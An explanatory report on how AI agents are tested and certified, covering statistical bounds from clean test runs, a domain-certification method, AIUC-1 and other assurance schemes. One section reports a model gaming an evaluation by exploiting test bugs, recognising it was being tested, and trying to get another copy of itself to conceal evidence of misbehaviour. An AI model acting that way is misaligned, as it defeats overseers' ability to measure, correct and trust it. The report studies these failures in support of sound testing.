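In the first round the agent gets no help. If it reaches the required success rate on all the main tasks, it counts as level 5 on the scale, where the user only observes. If it falls short, the user approves or rejects its proposals in the next round, as at level 4. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice and feedback, as at level 3, and so on down the scale. The testers then use the record of the user's involvement to assign a level. Since five rounds take a lot of resources, testers can start at the level they expect and move up or down.

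Suppose the bank requires correct recommendations on 90% of alerts. The agent reaches 78% alone, which is all an ordinary benchmark would measure. It reaches 86% when an analyst can reject its proposals, and 93% when the analyst also answers its questions. A final approval step is therefore not enough, and the bank needs analysts with time to answer questions during the investigation.

The method has some weaknesses as evidence for a certificate. The required success rate is an average, so testers would still need floors. The result also depends on who helps, because an experienced investigator may help an agent succeed where a new recruit could not. Each round should also use new tasks, because repeating the same ones gives the agent several chances to pass by luck.

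Feng and colleagues define autonomy by an agent's design, but their evaluation measures how much help the agent needs to succeed. An agent that can work alone may still be designed to ask before every step. The evaluation can't show that an agent will ask for approval when it should, as a limit on its autonomy requires.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose that testers run an agent n times, that the runs are independent, and that the agent never breaks a floor. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

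(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of such tests would have turned up a failure.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this leaves room for in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test has not shown this. An agent that fabricated no facts in 300 test runs could still fabricate 100 a month at a bank that handles 10,000 alerts a month. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean runs. A reported failure rate of 0%, such as OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra going beyond its authorised target, therefore means little without the number of runs.

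Testers also have to fix the number of runs in advance and report every attempt. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If its developer may start again after each failed attempt, the chance of a clean set of 300 runs within ten attempts rises to about 40%. Testers can deal with a failure honestly by including it in the calculation. One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the agent's failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

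The calculation assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they catch only 80% of fabricated facts, 300 apparently clean runs count as only about 240, and the bound rises to 1.25%. Testers often use another AI model as the judge, as Rabanser and colleagues do for rule violations, and that model may miss failures.

Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation about self-driving cars for the research institute RAND in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

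Agents are easier to test in that a bank can run thousands of copies at once against simulated tools without endangering anybody. Checking the results may be harder. If an analyst needs five minutes to look for fabricated facts in one draft, 30,000 drafts would take 2,500 hours. Hsu and colleagues' example claim for this agent lasts a month at most, so a bank could spend longer gathering the evidence than using it.

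For the most damaging actions, removing the agent's permission is usually better than testing whether it refrains. If an agent has no means of moving money, evaluators don't need 30,000 clean runs to show that it won't move any.

### Correlated failures and changed conditions

A test of 300 runs often consists of 30 cases run ten times each. If the agent's success depends mostly on the case, the ten runs of one case give nearly the same information, and the sample is closer to 30 than to 300. Survey statisticians have an approximate correction for this:

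effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. With ρ at 1, they count as 30, and the bound is close to 10%. A test without failures gives no way of estimating ρ, so it is safer to spend the budget on new cases than on more repeats, once testers have a rough idea of how much the agent's behaviour varies.

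Different cases can also share a cause of failure. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) describe running a money-laundering screening agent in "shadow mode" at a Vietnamese bank. It processed 27 customer applications correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A misconfigured rule in the software that converted Vietnamese names into plain Latin letters had dropped their accents. A thousand further tests with English names would not have exposed this fault, which could affect any Vietnamese customer.

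A bound on the failure rate also depends on the mix of cases tested. If 1% of alerts involve incomplete transaction histories, a random sample of 300 alerts will contain about three of them. If there are exactly three and the agent handles all 300 alerts correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1% for alerts in general but 63% for those with incomplete histories. If the bank later connects an unreliable database and a third of histories arrive incomplete, the 1% bound no longer applies. Testers therefore need enough runs of each important kind of case to calculate a useful bound for each.

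Random sampling estimates how often failures occur by chance, so the estimate does not hold when an attacker looks for one input that works and uses it repeatedly. A failure that random testing would find once in a million runs could happen every day after someone discovers the wording that triggers it. Bensalem and colleagues list calculating bounds from runs that are not independent as an open problem, and Hsu and colleagues leave open how many runs an agent needs when its behaviour varies or its errors could be serious.

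### VALID: a mathematical bound on off-topic text

One way to avoid the limits of sampling is to prove a bound that holds for every possible input, including an attacker's. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) does this for text with a method called VALID, which limits the probability that a language model will produce a given off-topic response, whatever the prompt.

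VALID uses two models. The large model L writes answers, and a small guide model G has seen only text from the permitted domain. When L proposes an answer y to a prompt x, the system compares how probable y is under each model and accepts it only if

log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

where N is the length of the answer in tokens (the small units of text that models process) and k sets how strict the check is. If the system rejects the answer, L tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system declines to answer. For the combined system M, Emde and colleagues prove that

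M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

for every prompt x. The reason is fairly simple. The system can output y only if L's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) times G's, and it has at most T chances to do so. Since G never sees the prompt, an attacker cannot raise G(y) by rewording the request.

Suppose G assigns each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 0.01, with k at 2 and a single try. The bound is about 1 in 100 trillion for a ten-token answer but rises to about 1 in 16,000 for a three-token answer.

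Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer-science news and medical questions. They set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic samples. In all three domains, 95% of the off-topic samples then had a bound below 1 in 10 billion.

Strict bounds make the check reject some useful answers. In the medical test, limiting the probability of every off-topic sample to 1 in 100,000 meant rejecting 15% of on-topic ones. On a standard set of medical questions, L alone scored 73.4%. When Emde and colleagues counted only correct answers that also passed the check, the score was 66.7% at a bound of 1 in 100,000 and 47.7% at 1 in 10 billion.

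The guarantee applies to each off-topic response separately, and there are so many of these that their combined probability could be much higher than that of any one. A million responses that each have a probability of one in a billion could together have a probability of one in a thousand. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the bounds over all forbidden responses, or even list those responses, so they certify against a finite sample.

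The guide model also ignores context. For example, a tax chatbot may correctly answer "Once a year" when asked how often to file a return, but it could give the same answer when asked how often to shower, because the words look like tax advice. A small guide model also cannot reliably tell a true statement from a similar false one, so VALID can keep a medical chatbot talking about medicine but does not make its advice correct.

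### Why a bound on text is not a bound on actions

Applying VALID directly to an agent's tool calls, which are also text, may not prevent harm, because a harmful call can look ordinary. "Close case 4417" is normal language in a bank's compliance department, and a guide model trained on that department's records should assign it a fairly high probability. The call is harmful only if the agent lacks the authority to close cases, or if case 4417 contains a real fraud. Tool calls also tend to be short, and short texts can have much weaker bounds, as the three-token example showed.

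The effect of a call depends on the state of the system that receives it. The same command to delete a folder might remove temporary files in the test environment and the only copy of the customer records in production. Several calls that are harmless individually can also cause harm together, which a check on each call would miss.

Some evidence suggests that agents are safer in what they write than in what they do. Bensalem and colleagues cite results from Agent-SafetyBench, which tested sixteen agents. The agents scored 68.4% for safe content but only 30.4% for safe behaviour. Current agents are newer and may score differently. Still, a good result on a text test is weak evidence about what an agent will do with its tools.

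Withholding a permission from an agent comes closest to guaranteeing that it won't take a given action, whatever the input. The limit holds as long as the permission system works and the bank has classified its tools correctly. It doesn't prevent mistakes within permitted actions, such as a wrong recommendation, so testers still have to count those failures.

### Simulated scenarios and a trust certificate

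Testers also need to know whether they have chosen the right cases. Tuan and Sanyal propose generating test cases from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts, roles and rules. For each regulation, their procedure creates at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a breach. For a rule with a threshold, such as the duty to report cash transactions above $10,000, it adds cases just above and just below. It also creates tests for business calculations, and attacks on each action the agent may take.

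In Tuan and Sanyal's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote scenarios in four ways for five combinations of industry and country: finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. Three repetitions gave 60 test suites of 30 scenarios, or 1,800 scenarios in total. They checked how many of 125 regulatory requirements the suites covered, and whether the scenarios exposed 25 faults they had planted in agents' instructions.

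| Information given to the scenario writer | Requirements covered | Planted faults detected when run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| A set of user types and scenario categories | 33% | 53% |
| Text extracts from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The full, structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The structured ontology had clearly higher coverage than the user types, including when two other models wrote the scenarios. Its lead over the other two methods was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The methods also did not differ significantly in detecting faults, though the ontology had the lowest detection figure in the main experiment. Higher coverage does not guarantee better fault detection, because a scenario can mention the right regulation without triggering the failure that matters.

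Tuan and Sanyal would record the results in a "trust certificate", a signed file that lists the agent's version, its limits, the scenarios and the outcome. An agent that passes at least 95% of scenarios is approved, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's approval, and one that passes less than 80% is rejected. No agent in the pilot reached 95%. The design includes software that would block a rejected agent from production, but they had not yet built it.

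The pass mark lets an agent make up for a serious failure with good results elsewhere, which floors are meant to prevent. For example, one of Tuan and Sanyal's limits is that an agent must never tell a customer that the bank has reported them for suspicious activity. An agent could do this in one scenario out of 100, pass the other 99 and still get approval. The proposal also requires a test suite to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, but the best method averaged 48%, so even an agent with a perfect score would not have been tested on about half of the listed requirements.

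Tuan and Sanyal also disclose limits to the evidence for the method. Claude Sonnet 4 judged all the results, including those from its own scenarios. One author designed both the ontology and the list of requirements, and founded the company that develops the platform. Nobody has calibrated the 80% and 95% thresholds against incidents in real deployments. The experiment gives some support for using structured knowledge of regulations to write tests, but very little for relying on the resulting certificate.

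### Agents that game or recognise the test

All of this evidence depends on the agent doing the task as the testers intended. METR (2026) found in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often did not. METR was trying to measure the model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

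METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would decide its score.

Under METR's normal rule, which counts cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

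A certifier should decide how to score cheating before the test, and should usually treat it as a finding in its own right. An agent that breaks the rules of a test to get a better score has gone outside its authorised limits, which is what the certifier wants to know about. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often agents cheat, so the certifier needs to test the agent with the instructions it will have in deployment.

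A subtler problem is that an agent may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. If it can tell that 3,000 alerts are artificial, 3,000 clean runs bound its failure rate only on alerts it takes for tests, not on real ones. More runs of the same kind would not help. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents inside the company, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

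METR finds this partly reassuring. The misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI's monitoring caught it, so METR thinks the same monitoring would probably have caught more dangerous tendencies too. It credits OpenAI for not training the model against its written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. But METR would become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A clean record could mean that an agent is safer or that it hides its misbehaviour better, and METR considers it impossible to tell which in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

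To make tests harder to game, Hsu and colleagues suggest that testers keep answers out of the agent's reach, try to manipulate the scoring software before an agent does, change the scenarios regularly, read transcripts and investigate unusual successes. A bank can also run the agent on real alerts in shadow mode, where its output has no effect, so that the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested. However, real alerts will rarely include the hostile or extreme cases that most need testing. Hsu and colleagues list how to guard against agents recognising tests among their open research questions.

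Evidence about an agent's permissions is much less vulnerable than evidence about its behaviour, because permissions hold whether or not the agent believes it is being watched. When testers have less reason to trust an agent's good behaviour, a certifier should put more weight on what the surrounding software makes impossible.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers who need such low rates therefore have to combine tests with evidence about the design, and they commonly set out the argument in a safety case. Feng and colleagues say a safety case consists of the objectives a system must meet to count as safe, arguments that it meets them, evidence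 for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

In a safety case for the alert-triage agent, the bank might claim that fabricated facts will lead to a wrong dismissal in no more than one alert out of 10,000. Tests support a fabrication rate of at most one in 1,000 drafts. A separate program checks every stated fact against the bank's records, and tests show that it misses at most one fabrication in ten. If its misses don't depend on the kind of fabrication, the combined rate is at most one in 10,000. Testing the agent and the program separately takes a few thousand runs, while testing the combined rate directly would take 30,000.

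But the agent may be most likely to invent a payment when the transaction history is incomplete, which is also when the program may be unable to check facts. In the worst case, the program misses every fabrication and the combined rate is still one in 1,000. To support the argument, testers need evidence that the two protections fail in different circumstances, which they can get by running both together on damaged records.

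Some arguments need several conditions to hold at once, such as a lawful plan, a suitable environment and safe execution. Bensalem and colleagues show how to combine the probabilities without assuming independence, by adding up the chances of failure. If each of three conditions has a probability of at least 99%, the probability that all three hold is at least 97%. This bound is cautious, but each 99% still needs supporting evidence and must apply to the setting in which the agent will work.

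Field data can strengthen the case after deployment. Ten thousand real alerts without a fabricated fact are better evidence than the same number of simulated ones, if somebody checked them properly and the deployment did not change during that time. Failures are useful too. If analysts find three fabrications in the first 1,000 alerts, the estimate of one in 1,000 was probably too optimistic, and the bank has to revisit the argument even if no fraud has got through.

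A safety case can have sound evidence for every claim and still omit an important danger. The safety case for the screening agent in Vietnam, for example, could have contained an excellent argument about the model without mentioning that the name-conversion software dropped accents. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge a related weakness in their method, since its tests will not cover any regulation that the ontology omits. The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they have little incentive to look for omissions. A certifier should ask someone else to try to find flaws in the argument.

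Strong evidence for some claims can also obscure weak evidence for others. Hsu and colleagues would label each material entry in a Profile by its source: a measurement, the running configuration, a signed document, a named owner's statement, or nothing. If a policy specifies read-only access but the agent's credential also allows writing, the Profile has to show the conflict. They also grade the evidence for each of the four axes separately, according to whether the institution has asserted the claim, tested it, or had an independent assessor test it. The lowest grade becomes the headline grade, so thousands of clean runs within the domain can't make up for an untested approval step.

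## Who certifies agents today, and what do the certificates establish?

A company that sells an AI agent can already pay an outside body to assess it. The main scheme written for agents is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Other assessments cover slightly different things, such as how a company manages its AI projects or how well a chatbot answers questions, so two certified agents may have passed quite different examinations.

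### What AIUC-1 requires

The July 2026 release of AIUC's standard has 51 active requirements in six groups. AIUC submitted the release with its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Group | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach, based on its task and the user's role |
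| Security | 10 | Prevent the agent from acting beyond its authorised privileges |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent output outside the agent's scope |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs that support audits and incident investigations |
| Society | 2 | Guard against misuse for cyberattacks |

Six of these requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The testers give the agent adversarial inputs, such as hidden instructions, and check whether it produces harmful, invented or out-of-scope output. They also test its tool calls and check for any other risks the vendor has listed for that agent.

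AIUC illustrates the process with a hypothetical agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The vendor shows the assessor how it restricts the agent to approved tools, limits the rate or value of its transactions and records its tool calls. An outside tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. The report lists the criteria for passing, the tester's findings, the vendor's fixes and the remaining risk. The institution that uses the agent decides whether that risk is acceptable.

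AIUC-1 therefore covers an agent's permitted actions fairly well but is weaker on the deployment domain. Its examples of out-of-scope output are political discussion and healthcare advice, which are easy to distinguish from most office work. Testers would only check whether a bank's alert-triage agent notices a subtler change, such as a shift from split deposits to false invoices, if someone had listed that failure as a risk.

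The standard contains even less about the autonomy tier. AIUC describes two relevant requirements as optional: flagging high-risk output for human review, and giving users a way to pause, stop or redirect the agent. Human approval of sensitive tool calls is a supplemental control, and none of the 51 requirements addresses whether human reviewers read what they approve. A buyer therefore can't assume that a person approves a certified agent's payments, and should ask which optional requirements the vendor chose.

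Under the requirement on hallucinations, the vendor must have outside experts evaluate invented output every three months, but there is no maximum rate. An agent that invents a fact in one answer out of 50 and another that does so in one out of 5,000 could both meet that requirement as written. Only the test report and the assessor's criteria would show the difference. For misuse in cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the vendor may "implement or document" guardrails, so documenting them without implementing them might be enough.

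### How the tests and the audit fit together

Schellman (2026) was the first firm authorised to audit for AIUC-1. It said in February that AIUC runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and writes a detailed report. AIUC's tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents. Sensiba, the accounting firm that AIUC accredited in November, reviews production code, configuration and logs.

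Audits and tests can each find problems that the other misses. Suppose a vendor limits its support agent to refunds of $500. An auditor can find the limit in the configuration and check in the logs that the software enforces it. But a tester may discover that the agent will give a customer $2,000 in four $500 refunds if the customer asks politely, which the auditor could easily miss. The audit, in turn, can find a missing control that none of the test cases needed.

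According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that contributed to the standard, a vendor stays compliant through quarterly adversarial testing and an annual review of its operational, legal and technical controls. The quarterly tests matter because vendors change their agents often, but they reveal less about controls that cannot be observed in a test, such as who inside the company may alter the agent's instructions. If someone widens a permission in the second month, the change may go unnoticed until the next annual review unless it affects how the agent behaves in a test.

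Before any of this, AIUC helps the vendor prepare. According to Schellman, the AIUC team works with the vendor to close gaps, which can include developing operational practices and updating policies and technical implementation. AIUC then tests the result. Schellman says that it acts only as an independent assessor and does not advise.

### Who holds the certificates

Most of the known certificate holders sell software. KPMG, whose US firm had its own agentic system certified, names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. Fin sells a customer service agent, Harvey sells a product for lawyers, and Cursor and Lovable sell tools for writing software. Fieldguide (2026), which sells agents to audit and advisory firms, announced its certificate in May after an audit by Schellman.

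UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, put a suite of products through more than 2,000 test scenarios. Its announcement doesn't give the number of failures. The scenarios also have to cover many kinds of failure. If AIUC had divided 2,000 of them equally among the six kinds of outside testing, each kind would have had about 333. Even with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for each kind would be about 0.9%. That bound would not apply to the agent's daily use, because adversarial scenarios are not a random sample of its work.

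The certificate covers UiPath's suite, which includes a product customers use to build their own agents. A bank that used it to build an alert-triage agent would add its own instructions, data and credentials, and nobody would have tested that combination. The certificate could still help the bank because it suggests that an outsider has examined the controls the platform supplies, but the bank would have to check whether it had switched them on.

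All of these accounts come from companies with something to sell. They are good evidence that a company obtained a certificate but weak evidence that its agents are safe. Some companies certified under AIUC-1 also help shape the standard. UiPath is a founding technical contributor, and KPMG is joining a consortium of more than 250 security leaders who advise on it. Industries normally help write their own standards because their engineers know the technology best, but buyers should know about this involvement.

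### The vendor chooses what to certify

The most useful criticism for a buyer is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", as Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor decides what counts as an agent and which agent to certify, with which tools and data flows and in what deployment context.

Suppose a vendor sells two versions of a support agent. One only answers questions, and the other can also change a customer's address and issue refunds. The vendor gets the first version certified and puts the AIUC-1 logo on its home page. A company that buys the second version could easily believe the certificate covers it.

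In its filing, AIUC proposed a definition of an agent for the FSB's glossary. It defined an agent roughly as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose, order and carry out actions with some autonomy. A shared definition would help settle borderline cases, but the vendor in the example could satisfy any definition and still certify the less dangerous version. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

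AIUC told the FSB that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has properly configured and controlled a particular use of AI. It wants banks to examine each important deployment themselves, or to bring in outsiders if they lack the skills or independence. It also warned that if many institutions rely on a few assurance providers or testing methods, they could all become falsely confident at once. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest in third-party assurance when it gave this advice, which makes its admission about the limits of its own certificate more credible.

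### One company in nearly every role

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance for the agents it certifies. Zeltser calls this chain of incentives the most consequential concern about AIUC-1, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. He compares the arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

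AIUC earns more if more vendors get certificates, and a difficult test would put some vendors off. AIUC also helps vendors prepare, which adds to this conflict of interest. If the AIUC team advised a vendor on how to design a safeguard, a failure in the later test would reflect badly on that advice. For this reason, international rules forbid accredited certifiers of management systems from consulting on those systems.

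The founders reply that the insurance business gives AIUC the opposite incentive, since it would suffer directly if certified agents caused losses. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that AIUC would track where agents go wrong. The argument has some merit, because an insurer that pays for a bad refund has a reason to find out how it happened and to demand a better control next time, which an auditor with a fixed fee may not have.

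The strength of this incentive depends on who pays the claims. AIUC would have a strong reason to test strictly if it bore the losses itself, but much less to lose if it only arranged policies for another insurer on commission. Suppose it earned $10,000 for arranging a policy, plus $5,000 if claims stayed low, and the insured agent then caused a $3 million loss. The other insurer would pay the $3 million, while AIUC would lose the $5,000 and perhaps some future business.

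The incentive also applies only to losses that a policy covers. A vendor may hold a certificate without buying AIUC's insurance, and some harms never become claims. If an agent wrongly rejects thousands of people's complaints, each person may lose too little to pursue the matter. The founders' argument would be more convincing if AIUC published how much of each loss it bears and what share of certified agents it insures.

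### The AICPA's involvement

Bramwell (2026) reported in October that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) had partnered with AIUC (*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The two organisations describe their product as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's existing scheme for reporting on a service company's general controls.

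The combination makes sense because the two schemes cover different things. A bank might learn from a SOC 2 report that a vendor promptly removes former employees' access to its systems, but not whether a hidden instruction in an invoice could make the vendor's agent send a payment. A buyer needs both kinds of evidence because someone who can break into the vendor's systems could change the agent's permissions, however well the agent resists hidden instructions.

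The AICPA's name may also make more accounting firms willing to do this work. The partnership doesn't settle the concerns about AIUC's many roles. In November, after it began, Sensiba still described AIUC as the body that accredits AIUC-1 auditors.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. An auditor might ask who approves a new AI product, how the company assesses its risks and what happens after a complaint. A vendor could answer all of these well and still sell an agent that fabricates payments, so the certificate does not establish that the vendor's agents behave reliably.

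Its main advantage over AIUC-1 is that the certifiers are themselves supervised. Certification bodies apply for accreditation to organisations such as ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes a July 2025 standard that adds requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meant to make them competent and consistent.

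A buyer can infer from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that an accredited outside body found a working system for managing AI. This helps predict how the vendor will behave after the sale, such as whether it will assess a new model's risks before installing it. The certificate gives little information about how any one agent performs. Zeltser recommends checking whether a vendor holds both certificates, as UiPath does.

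### BSI's assessments of applications and products

The British Standards Institution (BSI) works in several of these schemes. Three accreditation bodies have approved it to certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. It also audits operational controls for AIUC-1, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. In October 2026 it added three assessments of its own, described in Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

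One of them tests finished applications built on language models, such as chatbots and tools that summarise documents. BSI can measure whether answers are correct, relevant and consistent with the facts, and whether the language is toxic. It tests the application with the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails, so the result reflects daily use better than a test of the model alone. But these measures mostly assess text, so they could miss an agent that writes an accurate summary of a case and then closes the case without permission. The customer gets an evaluation of strengths and areas for improvement, which is closer to a test report than to a certificate.

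In another scheme, BSI examines how a developer identifies and controls the risks of one AI product. It bases the scheme on a risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and on the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. A successful developer receives a certificate, a technical report and the right to display BSI's Mark of Trust. A buyer may infer that the developer has a reasonable process for managing that product's risks. The technical report would be worth reading, because a developer can identify a risk correctly and still choose a weak control.

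The third scheme covers high-risk biometric systems under the EU's AI Act, such as software that identifies people at a distance or infers their emotions. BSI is still working towards the official status it needs for this, so its customers can only use the assessment to prepare.

Biometric Update also reports survey research, cited by BSI, in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. That figure suggests demand for certificates but doesn't show whether the extra trust would be justified.

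### A validation of banking agents

Bretton AI sells agents that check customers' identities, investigate possible money laundering and screen names against sanctions lists, which is much the same work as the alert-triage agent does in the earlier example. The Paypers reports that the accounting and advisory firm Kaufman Rossin has completed an independent validation of the agents.

Kaufman Rossin reviewed the agents' governance, processing and outputs, and whether their design was sound. The review included accuracy, stability, how well a reader can trace a decision, and how Bretton manages changes and monitors the agents in use. Banks have long commissioned this type of review for the statistical models they use to manage risk. Jason Chorlins of Kaufman Rossin praised the combination of language-model reasoning with fixed rules, structured output and mandatory human review before final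 decisions.

This is closer to a bank's concerns than a general test of resistance to attack. But the announcement gives no error rates, sample sizes or list of findings, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate the agents are. Mandatory human review helps only if analysts have time to examine the evidence, which will vary between Bretton's customers. A bank that wants to rely on the validation should ask for the full report and test the agents on its own alerts, with its own analysts.

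The assessments compare as follows.

| Assessment | What the assessor examines | Who does it | What a buyer may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | The agent or suite that the vendor puts in scope | AIUC tests, an accredited auditor reviews the controls, and AIUC issues the certificate | The agent had the required controls at the audit and has faced outside attacks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's system for managing AI | An accredited certification body | The organisation has working procedures for AI risk |
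| BSI performance assessment | A finished application built on a language model | BSI | How well the application answered in BSI's tests |
| BSI risk-management assessment | The handling of one product's risks | BSI | The developer identifies and controls that product's risks in a recognised way |
| Validation of Bretton's agents | One vendor's agents for financial-crime work | Kaufman Rossin | An outside firm has reviewed the design, outputs and controls |

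### Bank supervisors have not filled the gap

US supervisors give banks little help in deciding which of these assessments to accept. The April 2026 guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, does not cover agents, so a bank has no instruction to validate an agent as it would a credit model, though it must still control the agent's risks.

For Bretton's validation, Kaufman Rossin used a method familiar to banks from model risk management, although the guidance on model risk excludes this type of product. The method may well be suitable, since questions about accuracy, stability and monitoring also apply to agents. But it was designed for models that produce a number or a classification, so someone has to add tests for what an agent can do with its tools. Without a supervisory standard, two banks can ask for very different tests and both believe they have done enough.

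The FSB's draft practices, published for consultation in June 2026, are more specific. According to AIUC, they cover agents' access rights, limits on transactions, human approval, kill switches and the need to judge an agent's actions as well as its results. They also discuss independent audits and certificates as ways to manage suppliers. AIUC describes them as a menu of practices, so they don't give permission to use a particular agent. They could still become a common basis for what banks ask of vendors.

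### Conformity assessment in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, a process called conformity assessment. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that reconciles invoices generally is not.

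For certain biometric systems, an outside organisation may have to do this. It reviews the technical documentation, the provider's quality management system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets, and issues a certificate if the result is positive. The certificate has legal effect only if a member state has designated the organisation as a "notified body". Biometric Update reports that neither BSI nor its German competitor DEKRA had announced such a designation by October 2026, although the Dutch accreditation council had accredited DEKRA for this type of work in March.

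Providers of most other systems on the Act's main list of high-risk uses, including those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit, may carry out the assessment themselves. A buyer who is told that such an agent "conforms to the AI Act" may therefore be relying on the provider's own judgment. The bank's alert-triage agent would probably not need the assessment at all, because the Act's entry on credit assessment excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

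The EU has also postponed the requirements for this list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a vendor can prepare for conformity assessment and advertise that it has prepared, but the law doesn't require it to pass one.

### A regulator that approved one task

In January 2026 the state of Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health-technology company, in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state used a law that lets it relax certain rules for a limited trial.

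The conditions look much like a deployment domain. The patient must be in Utah and already have a prescription for the medicine. The system may renew about 190 common medicines, mostly for chronic conditions. It may not renew pain medicines, drugs for attention-deficit disorder or injections, and it must pass a case to a doctor if it is uncertain. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system continues alone.

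That last condition is a sensible start, but 250 cases are too few to reveal rare errors. If the doctors find no mistakes in them, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1.2%, or roughly one renewal in 83. The review may be enough to detect a system that often misses an obvious problem, but it would probably not detect a dangerous drug interaction that affects one patient in 2,000. Renewals are also easier than first prescriptions, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so success in the pilot would not justify letting the system prescribe new treatments.

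A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would go further by allowing an AI system to qualify under federal law as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The state would have to authorise the system by statute, and the Food and Drug Administration would have to approve, clear or authorise the technology. The bill doesn't set an accuracy threshold, limit the types of drug or require a doctor to review prescriptions. It leaves those decisions, which matter more to patients than the change in legal status, to the state and the agency.

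Unlike any of the private certificates, Utah's permission allows an act that the state's rules would otherwise restrict. It also specifies the task, the excluded drugs and the point at which a doctor takes over. An AIUC-1 certificate may involve more testing against attack, but a vendor can obtain one without such precise limits on the agent's job.

### Do certified agents fail less often?

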